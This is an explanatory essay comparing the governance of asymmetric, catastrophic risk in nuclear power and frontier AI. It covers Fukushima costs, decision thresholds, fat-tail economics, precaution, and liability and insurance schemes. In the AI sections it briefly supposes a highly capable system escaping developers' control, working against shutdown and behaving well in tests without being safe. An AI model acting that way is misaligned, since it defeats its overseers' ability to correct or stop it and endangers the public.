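# Asymmetric failure and the governance it requires, from nuclear power to frontier AI

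## What an asymmetric failure is

An asymmetric failure is one whose loss is far larger than the gain from any single decision that risks it. A nuclear operator who postpones a repair to keep selling electricity gains a few weeks of income. If that repair was needed to prevent a meltdown, the clean-up takes decades and the loss can exceed everything the plant would ever have earned. Part of the difficulty is that most such decisions turn out well, so the people who make them gain a lot of experience of the shortcut working.

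The definition compares sizes and leaves out probability. An asymmetric failure may be so unlikely that the risk is worth taking, and judging whether it is requires a decision rule that weights the loss by its probability. Asymmetry alone is a reason to examine tail risk, the risk of rare, extreme outcomes. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long experience of governing tail risk, and people who want rules for the most capable AI systems often borrow from them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, though critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and quick to change.

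### One reactor's yearly gain and the cost of Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and triggered meltdowns in three of its reactors. Poneman and Gillispie (2026), in *Japan's Energy Picture Fifteen Years Post-Fukushima*, also blame blind spots in the design, poor safety procedures and lax regulation. In January 2026 a state compensation fund and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), drew up a business plan that contains an unusually well-documented pair of figures on the accident (原子力損害賠償・廃炉等支援機構、東京電力ホールディングス, *第五次総合特別事業計画*, 2026).

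Running one reactor of 1,356 megawatts improves TEPCO's result by about 100 billion yen (some $630 million) a year, assuming its output replaces electricity at the market price of about 13.5 yen per kilowatt-hour. The loss from the accident is about 23.4 trillion yen (close to $150 billion), or about 234 years of that gain. Of this, 15.4 trillion yen is for compensation, decontamination and the storage of contaminated soil and waste, and about 8 trillion yen is for decommissioning the wrecked plant.

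These are planning figures, and the 8 trillion dates from 2016. Japan's Board of Audit used narrower figures in a report to the cabinet on 5 November 2026, covered in 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). TEPCO estimated that it must pay 13.76 trillion yen in compensation, including decontamination and storage, up from 12.32 trillion in 2021, and the auditors expect the amount to rise further. Decommissioning would cost at least 5.83 trillion. The total of 19.6 trillion is best treated as a minimum, because TEPCO cannot yet estimate much of the cost of removing the melted fuel. With either set of figures, the ratio is around two hundred to one.

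Using a year of operation also tends to overstate the gain, because the decisions that risk an accident are usually smaller, such as whether to run for another month before fixing something. A month is worth about 8 billion yen, so the loss is about 2,800 times the gain.

Even divided among the three reactors that melted, the Fukushima bill is more than a reactor would bring in over its lifetime. Each reactor's share is 7.8 trillion yen, while a reactor bringing in 100 billion yen a year would make 6 trillion over sixty years. A power company's earnings may understate what a reactor is worth to the country, but the bill is also large by a broader measure. World Nuclear News' *JAIF estimates economic impact from nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body with an incentive to estimate generously, put the economic impact of a 1,200-megawatt plant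 over its whole life at 4.3 trillion yen. By that measure, Fukushima cost as much as about five plants contribute over their lifetimes. The official bill also omits some large items, including the fuel Japan imported while its other reactors stood idle.

### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the heat produces steam that drives a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep producing heat as they decay. Just after shutdown, this decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full thermal power. A day later it is about half a percent, which is still about 20 megawatts in a large unit that produces nearly 4,000 megawatts of heat in normal operation. Pumps must carry this heat away without interruption for a long time after shutdown.

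If it does stop, the water around the fuel boils away. The exposed fuel heats up, and its metal cladding reacts with steam, releasing hydrogen and more heat. Eventually the fuel melts. Core damage, the engineers' term for overheating that destroys a reactor's fuel, is the main step toward a large release of radiation. The remaining barrier is the containment, a sealed structure of steel and concrete around the reactor.

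The three accidents that have destroyed the cores of large power reactors show how much the containment matters. At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, about half the core melted in 1979, and the containment held almost everything in. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no comparable structure. At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out the backup power for the pumps, and three cores melted over the following days. The containments leaked, and hydrogen explosions tore open the buildings.

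### Where trial and error works

Most industries can learn from their failures and fix the causes afterwards. When a software update crashes some customers' machines, for example, the company's engineers read the crash reports and ship a fix. This approach works only if failures happen often enough for people to learn from them, the damage from each one is limited, and recovery is possible.

Passenger aviation is a borderline case. A crash is irreversible for those it kills, but the total damage is limited. The worst accident on record, the collision of two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) compares that toll with the far larger losses conceivable in nuclear power and biology. Airlines could absorb the loss, and they changed how crews and controllers talk to each other.

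For severe accidents, reactors fail all three conditions. They fail on frequency because severe accidents are too rare for the operating record to show how small the risk is. If every reactor has the same small chance p of core damage in any year, the chance that n reactor-years pass without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn reaches 3. So a clean record of n reactor-years rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only values of p above about 3/n. Before March 2011 Japan had accumulated roughly 1,500 reactor-years without a destroyed core. That record was compatible with a p as high as 1 in 500, which for a fleet of 54 reactors would mean an accident about every nine years. Showing from the record alone that p is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean reactor-years. The whole world has accumulated about 20,000, and that record includes severe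 accidents.

The cost figures rule out a ceiling on losses, and recovery has been slow. Some 160,000 people fled the radiation from Fukushima, AP (2026) reported, and more than 22,600 were still living as evacuees in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026). TEPCO still aims to finish decommissioning in 2051, an executive told Jiji Press for *15 Years On* (2026), although its own business plan allows 12 to 15 years just to prepare for removing the melted fuel on a large scale. The state advanced the funds for compensation, and the auditors calculated that it will recover them in fiscal 2050 if TEPCO meets its targets, or in fiscal 2065 if the company's share price and special contributions stay where they are.

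Some of the loss also falls on people who had no part in the decision. An opinion article at Just Security (2025) cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. The article adds that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. The first figure probably overstates the accident's effect, since American utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before 1979 because of cost and weak demand. Still, Germany closed its reactors after the Fukushima accident in Japan, though German operators had no say in how TEPCO ran the plant.

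Trial and error is still useful in a nuclear plant. Pumps fail and valves stick all the time, and operators learn from these failures, but they cannot wait for meltdowns and learn from them in the same way.

### How a frontier AI model comes into use

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, first until it predicts text well and then until it does well on tasks that the developer scores. Because programmers do not write the resulting abilities in, the developer has to find out afterwards what the model can do. This is done through evaluation, in which staff or outsiders give the model test problems, including dangerous ones, and see how far it gets and how it behaves.

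Developers often use a model internally before the public hears of it. Their employees have it write code and run experiments, so a hazard can arise before the model is released. The developer may then release the model by selling access while keeping the weights on its own computers, which lets it change or withdraw the model later. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can copy them and they can't be recalled.

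Many models now work as agents. Software connects the model to a computer, where it issues a command, reads the result and issues the next one, sometimes for hours with little human checking. A wrong command takes effect straight away and may delete files or send money, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it.

### Which conditions may fail for AI

Ordinary AI failures are frequent and mostly small, and developers fix them by trial and error with fair success. It is less clear whether that experience applies to catastrophes. It would if a catastrophe were a bigger version of a familiar mistake. But if a catastrophe requires an ability that earlier models lacked, developers will have no trials to learn from before the first model that has it. Abilities change quickly between models. Ortega recounts that OpenAI rated its GPT-4o model a "low" risk for cyberattacks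 and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2024, then rated its Deep Research system "medium" on both early the next year. A reactor, by contrast, keeps roughly the same design for decades, so its record is at least evidence about the same machine.

The maximum damage is also uncertain. Ortega, who wrote the paper at Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, describes three routes to thousands of deaths within months. A model could help malicious people build a biological weapon. It could help them find and exploit software flaws for a large attack on critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Or developers could lose control of a highly capable system whose aims differ from theirs, and the system could then do either of those things itself. Ortega calls this last route more speculative. In March 2025 he wrote that publicly available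 systems did not yet seem to pose much danger, but models have become far more capable since. Around the time of his paper, according to Just Security, OpenAI described its models as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

Recovery depends on how the failure happens. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block a misuse or withdraw the model within hours, which is a far better position than TEPCO's. That option disappears once the weights are public, and it does nothing about a pathogen already in circulation. If developers lose control of a system, it might work against their attempt to shut it down.

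Informed people's estimates of how likely any of this is differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Hatz lists disagreement about the risks among the differences that critics see between AI and the nuclear domain. Reactor engineers disagree too, but they can break a meltdown into steps (power fails, the backup generator fails to start, the valve sticks) and look up how often each has happened. Most of the steps to an AI catastrophe have no such record. Skeptics argue that knowing how to make a weapon still leaves practical obstacles to building one, and that defenders can use the same AI as attackers. Those who are more worried reply that these obstacles shrink as models improve, and that a model may behave well in tests without being safe. The failure of trial and error is an established fact for reactors, but for frontier AI it is a possibility that one has to plan for without knowing how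 likely it is.

### The institutional responses

Societies have developed several substitutes for learning from disasters. Liability law and compulsory insurance try to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. Safety goals set a maximum frequency for catastrophes, and engineers design to meet that limit. Independent oversight is examination by a body that does not profit from the activity, cannot be dismissed by those it examines, and can get the facts. Mandatory incident reporting requires operators to disclose accidents and near misses, which are events that could have become serious accidents but did not, so that people can learn from them before a catastrophe occurs. Independent investigation assigns people with no stake in the findings to look for the causes. Checkpoints halt a process, such as the start-up of a reactor or the release of a model, until the operator has shown that it meets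 stated conditions. Operators often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

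## How a possible catastrophe changes the decision rule

Suppose a project brings a gain B if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails, and it fails with probability p. Its expected value, the average result over many such projects, is (1 − p)B − pL. This is positive only if p is below B/(B + L), so someone who wants the best average result should go ahead below that threshold and stop above it.

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold for the probability of failure is one half, and it makes sense to go ahead whenever success is more likely than failure. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 10,000. If an engineer is 99.9 percent sure that a repair can wait, the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is ten times too high for this bet, although that level of confidence would reassure most managers.

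B is the gain over the next-best option, which is often to delay. An operator who runs a damaged reactor for another month instead of fixing it now gains a month's income. At Fukushima, the loss was about 2,800 times a month's gain, so running the reactor for the extra month would be worthwhile only if the chance of it causing such an accident were below about 1 in 2,800.

### Why a clean record is not enough

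The 3/n limit on what can be inferred from reactor-years without a failure applies to any series of failure-free trials, and statisticians call it the rule of three. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 such trials, which would take 577 years at a plant that made one risky decision a week.

Someone who cares only about averages could accept fewer trials. If they start by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, their average estimate after n clean trials is 1/(n + 2), which reaches the threshold after about 10,000 trials, still more than 190 years of weekly decisions. Engineers who understand the machine can start from a much lower estimate and need fewer trials, but then most of their confidence comes from the engineering rather than the record.

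Small risks also add up. A thousand decisions that each carry a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe together carry a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. The total is the same whether one company makes all thousand decisions or ten companies make a hundred each. There is a 90.5 percent chance that all thousand turn out well and give no sign of the risk. Keeping the total risk to 1 percent would require each decision to be about ten times safer.

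### What a second check is worth

If experience can't show that a project is safe enough, the alternative is to look for fatal flaws before it goes ahead. With the same gain of 1 and loss of 10,000, suppose one project in 1,000 has a flaw that will cause the catastrophe. Each check catches 80 percent of fatal flaws, wrongly stops 20 percent of sound projects and lowers the payoff by 0.1. Every project goes through every check and goes ahead only if it passes them all.

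| Checks | Sound projects stopped | Chance that an approved project fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 in 1,000 | −9.0 |
| One | 20% | 1 in 4,000 | −1.3 |
| Two, independent | 36% | 1 in 16,000 | +0.04 |
| Two, the second missing half of what the first missed | 36% | 1 in 6,400 | −0.56 |

With one check, sound projects bring in about 0.8 on average. One fatal flaw in five still gets through, which subtracts 0.001 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 2, and the check subtracts another 0.1. The result is −1.3, which is much better than −9.0 but still worse than the zero from abandoning the project.

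If a second, independent check catches 80 percent of the flaws the first missed, the expected loss from catastrophe drops from 2 to 0.4. The project becomes barely worth doing, even though the two checks together stop more than a third of sound projects. If the second check catches only half of the flaws the first missed, the expected loss is 1 and the project is again not worth doing.

The difference between these two cases is 0.6, or six times the price of a check, and is due entirely to independence. To break even, the second check can miss at most 22 percent of the flaws that got past the first. Even a fully independent check misses 20 percent, which leaves very little room for dependence between the two. Two reviewers who read the same test report, for instance, will both overlook a flaw the test did not cover, however careful they are.

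More checks do not always help. With these numbers, a third independent check raises the expected value to about +0.13, but a fourth lowers it to just below zero, because the value lost by stopping more sound projects outweighs the added safety.

### When the probability and the loss are both unknown

So far p and L have been known numbers. If L is fixed but p is uncertain, the formula can use the average estimate of p. The calculation is much harder when the loss has no clear upper limit, because the expected loss is then a sum over ever larger and rarer disasters.

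Suppose a loss of 10,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which adds 1 to the expected loss. If each tenfold larger loss is a hundred times less likely, the larger losses add 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total approaches about 1.1. If each is only five times less likely, they add 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when its extremes become rare only slowly.

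Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people who learn from limited data will tend to end up with fat tails. Martin Weitzman was an economist at Harvard, and he called his result the dismal theorem. In outline:

1. People mind a loss more the poorer it leaves them. In the utility function that economists most often use, the value of one more unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
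2. Future growth in consumption is uncertain. If it follows a bell curve of known width, disasters become rare so quickly that the average stays finite.
3. Nobody knows the width, and people have to estimate it from a finite number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that could have produced those observations turns the bell curve into a different one, the Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the tails of the second are fat.
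4. As the shock to growth gets larger, its probability now shrinks only as a power of its size, while the harm grows exponentially. An exponential eventually outruns any power, so the average becomes infinite.

More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount changes the outcome of the fourth step. Weitzman proved the result for bell curves and many other starting distributions. Taken literally, it means society should give up an unlimited amount today for one extra unit of guaranteed future consumption.

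Weitzman did not take this result literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, at which people die, and tied that minimum to λ, which measures how much consumption people want in return for accepting a small risk of death. For one person's life, λ is very roughly 100 times yearly consumption. For the survival of civilization it is presumably much larger, but nobody knows how much.

With Weitzman's utility function and a typical degree of risk aversion, it is worth paying a share pλ/(1 + pλ) of consumption to remove a catastrophe of probability p. In his own example, p is 0.005 and λ is 1,000, so the share is 83 percent. With a λ of 100, it is 33 percent. The answer is now finite, but it depends heavily on λ, which nobody can measure. This sensitivity was Weitzman's main point. He thought that analysts who leave out the extreme tail because its probability is speculative are in effect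 setting that probability to zero.

The theorem matters much less where something limits the damage in advance. Fukushima's cost is roughly 4 percent of Japan's annual output, so a reactor operator can use the ordinary threshold. Weitzman listed pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems" among the hazards that might have no such limit, though he considered none of them as worrying as climate change. The long record of past asteroid collisions, for example, gives a fairly good estimate of their probability.

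### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, agreed that tails sometimes matter a great deal, but argued in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions.

Nordhaus first criticized the utility function. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If the utility function treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, society should pay that amount whether the probability of impact is one in ten billion or one in a number with a million zeros. Nobody behaves this way, and Nordhaus proposed treating the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely so.

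He also showed that a fat tail alone does not produce the infinity. In his simplified version, the probability of an economic collapse shrinks as a power k of its depth, and the theorem holds only if risk aversion exceeds 1 + k. He estimated k from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of his estimates lay between about 2.3 and 4.5. If k is 3, risk aversion would have to exceed 4, which is higher than economists usually find and twice the value Weitzman used.

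This is useful evidence about national disasters, but it only partly answers the question. The most extreme observations all come from one country, Liberia, and a country in ruins can still trade with other countries and receive aid from them. The sample includes no collapse of the whole world economy.

Nordhaus also objected that the theorem leaves out policy. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their tail would have no bearing on what anyone should do, however fat it was. He suggested a practical test, using the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out how far from the fault to build if they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance a year, then repeat the calculation with rarer and rarer ones included. They can stop if the answer stays near 100 meters, but if it rises to 200, 400 and 1,000 meters and keeps growing, the policy depends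 on the tail.

### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He conceded that the infinity was an artifact that any cap would remove, but repeated that the result would then depend on the cap. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If that function breaks down at the extremes, those models are unreliable there too.

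Weitzman replied that waiting to see how bad the warming gets and then correcting course, as critics had also suggested, works only if the correction can take effect in time. About 70 percent of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air is still there after ten years, 35 percent after a hundred and 20 percent after a thousand. He wanted economists to keep doing cost-benefit analysis while showing how much their results depend on assumptions about extremes. He was not calling for drastic measures regardless of cost.

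Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the criticisms of the theorem and found that only those of the utility function held up. One criticism that failed was some economists' objection that an infinite value for the first unit set aside for the future does not justify setting aside everything, much as a starving person would give anything for the first loaf of bread but not for the hundredth. Millner argued that this assumes people can send wealth into the future with certainty, and that without this assumption the theorem can apply to the whole policy. A different utility function, however, gives finite answers even with fat tails. Choosing one means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be for society, which Millner regarded as partly an ethical question that more climate data would not settle.

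### Precaution and its critics

Lawyers and environmentalists have approached the same problem with much less mathematics, using the precautionary principle, which means roughly "better safe than sorry" and comes in many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A group of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further, calling for precautions even where nobody had fully established cause and effect and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

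In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every course of action carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them. A regulator deciding on a new drug risks side effects by approving it and untreated disease by blocking it. Sunstein thought the principle looks workable only because people notice some risks and overlook the rest. For example, they tend to mind losses more than missed gains and to trust whatever seems natural.

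The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* collects replies to Sunstein. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and in many historical cases the harm from acting and the harm from waiting were far from equal. Sunstein's charge does defeat a rule that any risk can trigger, but it is weaker against a rule for cases where one of these harms is much greater than the other. Such a rule still has to count the risks that the precaution creates. Sunstein also considered the weaker versions of the principle trivial, since everyone already accepts that absolute proof is unnecessary. The entry answers that people have often used the lack of proof as a reason to delay, and it gives asbestos as an example of a danger that regulators recognized too late.

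Sunstein later proposed two narrower principles. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an option, meaning they pay something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

The earlier example shows how waiting for more information can be worthwhile. Suppose that p is either zero or 1 in 1,000, with equal chances, and that a study costing 0.1 will reveal which. Going ahead at once has an expected value of about −4, and abandoning the project has a value of zero. Waiting for the study and going ahead only if p is zero has an expected value of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An AI developer has a similar option to wait, but loses it once it publishes its model's weights. Sunstein cautions that precautions can also do irreversible harm.

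His other principle is to take special care against the worst case when it could be catastrophic. One reason is that people tend to underrate the expected cost of very large losses. Another is that sometimes nobody can put a probability on the outcome, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, who described it in 1921. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) doubted that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10 percent or 60 percent.

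Complete ignorance about the probability of a catastrophe is rare, and a range is often enough to make a decision. If experts can say only that the probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, a project with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 should stop, because the whole range is above the threshold. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis. It can't settle the decision when the range includes the threshold.

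When a choice could lead to catastrophe, some philosophers recommend maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stephen Gardiner, whose version Sunstein discusses, would use it only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, the threat is realistic, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the decision-makers care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.

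The last condition is hard to meet for a promising technology. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) warned that a regulator who eliminates the worst cases may also eliminate "miracles", which are unlikely but enormous benefits. In 2024 he applied this to AI, where doing so would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. In the formula, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a payoff of 1 million adds 1,000 to B. With a loss of 10,000, this raises the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11.

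How much this matters depends on the decision. A permanent ban on a technology gives up the miracle, so all of it belongs in B. A three-month delay for another check usually gives up only three months of it, although that loss is also irreversible for people who would have been cured in those months. Most decisions that risk an asymmetric failure are more like the delay than the ban.

### Tiny probabilities and unlimited losses

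If L is large enough, the threshold B/(B + L) falls below any probability that anyone could estimate, so a far-fetched story about the end of the world is enough to rule out almost anything. By the same arithmetic, an equally far-fetched promise of paradise would justify almost any risk.

Capping the loss, as Nordhaus suggested, removes the absurdity. With a λ of 1,000 and a probability of one in ten billion, Weitzman's formula gives a willingness to pay of one ten-millionth of consumption, which seems reasonable. But someone has to choose the cap. Gardiner would ignore threats that are not credible, but Sunstein noted that this is awkward because dismissing a threat as unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability. Still, some cutoff is hard to avoid. A society that faced a thousand possible catastrophes and paid heavily to eliminate each one could spend all its money on the first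 few and have none left for more ordinary dangers that are almost certain to happen.

Much of the argument about AI does not depend on probabilities this small. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe would be 10,000 times the gain from taking some step. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 has an ordinary reason to stop or add checks, while someone who puts it at 1 in 100,000 has an ordinary reason to proceed. Although Sunstein criticizes precaution, he concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he named AI as a possible case.

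Once people have agreed on B and L, they can calculate how sure they need to be and roughly how much an independent check is worth to them. But arithmetic can't establish how bad the end of a city or a civilization would be, or which threats are credible enough to count. Nuclear regulators have settled part of this by setting numerical safety goals. Where nobody has done so, whoever makes the decision also makes these judgments, and a company that collects the gain has a reason to underestimate a loss that would fall mostly on other people.

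## What liability and insurance can and cannot do

Liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm. The economic case for it is that a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have no reason to underestimate the loss. If the company expects to pay the full loss L after a catastrophe, its threshold for taking the risk is B/(B + L), the same as society's, and nobody has to tell it which precautions to take. Regulation, by contrast, imposes requirements before any harm occurs.

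Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

### Shavell's conditions for reactors and AI

Liability leaves safety decisions to the company, so it works best when the company knows more than the government. Reactor operators know their pumps and valves better than any inspector, but a regulator sees every plant and may spot a problem that one operator has never met. AI developers have a larger advantage, since they have the weights and test results and employ many of the experts. But a developer may know little more than anyone else about how likely a catastrophe is. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*,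 showed that a company that underestimates the harm it could do takes even less care under liability.

Victims also have to be able to trace the harm to someone they can sue. They can easily trace a meltdown to the plant, but usually not a particular cancer twenty years later. For AI, it depends on where the model runs. If an agent running on a developer's servers breaks into a hospital's network, the developer's logs may show what happened, but if terrorists run a published model on their own computers, there may be no logs.

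When accidents are rare, liability is cheaper to run than regulation, because inspectors must be paid every year while courts cost little until someone is harmed. But the United States has only 94 operating power reactors and a handful of frontier AI developers, so supervising them would cost little compared with a catastrophe.

That leaves the ability to pay, which is the biggest problem for both technologies.

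### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. A company can lose no more than its assets, however much harm it causes. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because it stands to lose only its $100 million.

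A precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 10,000 is worth $100 million to society. A company with $100 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution is worth $10 million to the company, which will not buy it for $50 million. If the company also expects victims to sue successfully only half the time, the precaution is worth just $5 million to it.

The same limit also leads the company to take risks that society should reject. For a gain of $100 million, society should accept at most about a 1-in-10,000 chance of the trillion-dollar loss, but the company would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance.

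Some AI developers are worth far more than $100 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is worth trillions. Their wealth narrows the gap, but much of a company's market value consists of expected future profits, and the catastrophe that led to the lawsuits could also wipe out those profits.

Shavell found that negligence gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. If the chance of the trillion-dollar loss is 1 in 1,000 without the precaution, the company's expected payment is $100 million. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces this by only $10 million, which is less than its $50 million cost. Under negligence, if the courts consider the precaution proper care, buying it removes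 the whole $100 million, so the company buys it. But courts must then know what proper care is, which is hard with a technology that changes every few months.

Insurance could fill the gap between W and L, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. In the example, nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the company would never have borne. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. In Shavell's analysis, the insured company takes proper care if the insurer can observe precautions and charge less for them. Otherwise, the company may take less care than it would with no insurance, because its own assets are no longer at stake. Insurers may fail to see, in Shavell's example, how well a utility trains its reactor operators.

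In Shavell's model, it is usually best to use liability and regulation together. The regulator sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum. But if a company's assets are small enough compared with the harm it could cause, or lawsuits are unlikely enough, liability adds nothing to regulation.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build reactors, but insurers would not cover the largest possible accidents. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which caps the industry's liability and arranges in advance who pays. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American civilian reactors, lists the current amounts in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

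1. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. For a site with one reactor, the premium averaged about $1.1 million in 2025.
2. If damages exceed $500 million, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this raises about $15 billion. Operators owe this money only after an accident, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the arrangement as self-insurance by the industry.
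3. If a court finds that this may still be too little, operators can owe another 5 percent, or about $7.9 million per reactor. This adds $750 million.
4. Beyond the total of about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further relief, but it has not promised to pay, so taxpayers or the victims bear the rest.

The system has been seriously tested once, by the accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later settled a class action over economic losses. They paid about $71 million in all, roughly half of the $140 million in private insurance then available, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

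An accident like Fukushima would exhaust the American Price-Anderson pool. Compensation, decontamination and waste storage for Fukushima come to about $97 billion, six times what the pool could raise. Price-Anderson also does not pay for cleaning up the plant itself, for which the NRC requires separate insurance of at least $1.06 billion per site. That is about a fiftieth of the planned cost of decommissioning Fukushima Daiichi. European cover is smaller than the American pool. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention on nuclear liability provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from member states jointly.

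### Subsidy or workable compromise

Critics of the cap call it a subsidy, because operators do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents they could cause. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely those accidents are. If a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an accident as costly as Fukushima, the $81 billion above the cap is an expected loss of about $800,000 a year. At 1 in 10,000, it is about $8 million, or seven times the average premium for a single-reactor site. Either amount is small next to what a large reactor earns, so charging for it would probably close few plants. The stronger objection is that the cap gives operators less reason to take care. An operator with one reactor owes at most about $166 million on top of its insurance, even if it has billions in other assets that an uncapped lawsuit could reach.

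Defenders of liability caps reply that bankruptcy would limit what an operator pays anyway. Japanese law sets no cap on what a reactor operator owes, yet TEPCO could not pay for Fukushima without money from the state. With a cap, insurers know the most they can lose, so they are willing to offer cover. Victims also have a fund to claim from without first having to compete with a bankrupt company's other creditors.

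I think defenders of the Price-Anderson Act have the better case on compensating victims, at least up to $16 billion. The Act does less to deter carelessness, because most of the money comes from operators other than the one that had the accident. This gives operators a reason to watch each other, which they do partly through peer inspections.

### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the use of certain weapons, or harm to critical infrastructure.

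The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only against the developer, not against companies that had built on the model. It would be capped, because Trout expects premiums to be unaffordable otherwise. He doubts that a cap much above roughly $200 billion would make developers any more careful, and thinks it would mostly lead them to do less.

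Trout would require developers to carry liability insurance. Besides the judgment-proof problem, he worries about a winner's curse, in which the developers that get ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now for a risk they might otherwise dismiss. He also expects insurers to inspect developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done.

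In the earlier example, a $200 billion cap raises the value of the precaution from $10 million to $20 million, if the premium fully reflects the lower risk. Justifying spending $50 million on it would take a cap above $500 billion. Trout does not claim that insurance can replace regulation, and he would have governments cover the risks that private insurers cannot.

Raising the money would also be harder than for reactors. A cap of $200 billion is 400 times the private insurance on a nuclear site. If five developers split the $200 billion after an accident, each would owe $40 billion, possibly while investors were abandoning the whole industry.

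### Pricing, proof and safety

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims, but there are none for catastrophic AI failures. Nuclear insurers faced the same problem and modeled how accidents could happen, which is harder to do for AI. If estimates of the yearly chance of a catastrophe run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the fair premium for $100 billion of cover ranges from $1 million to $100 million. Trout notes that insurers charge extra for such uncertainty, so they could put a price on AI catastrophe, but the price would be a poor guide to which developer is safer.

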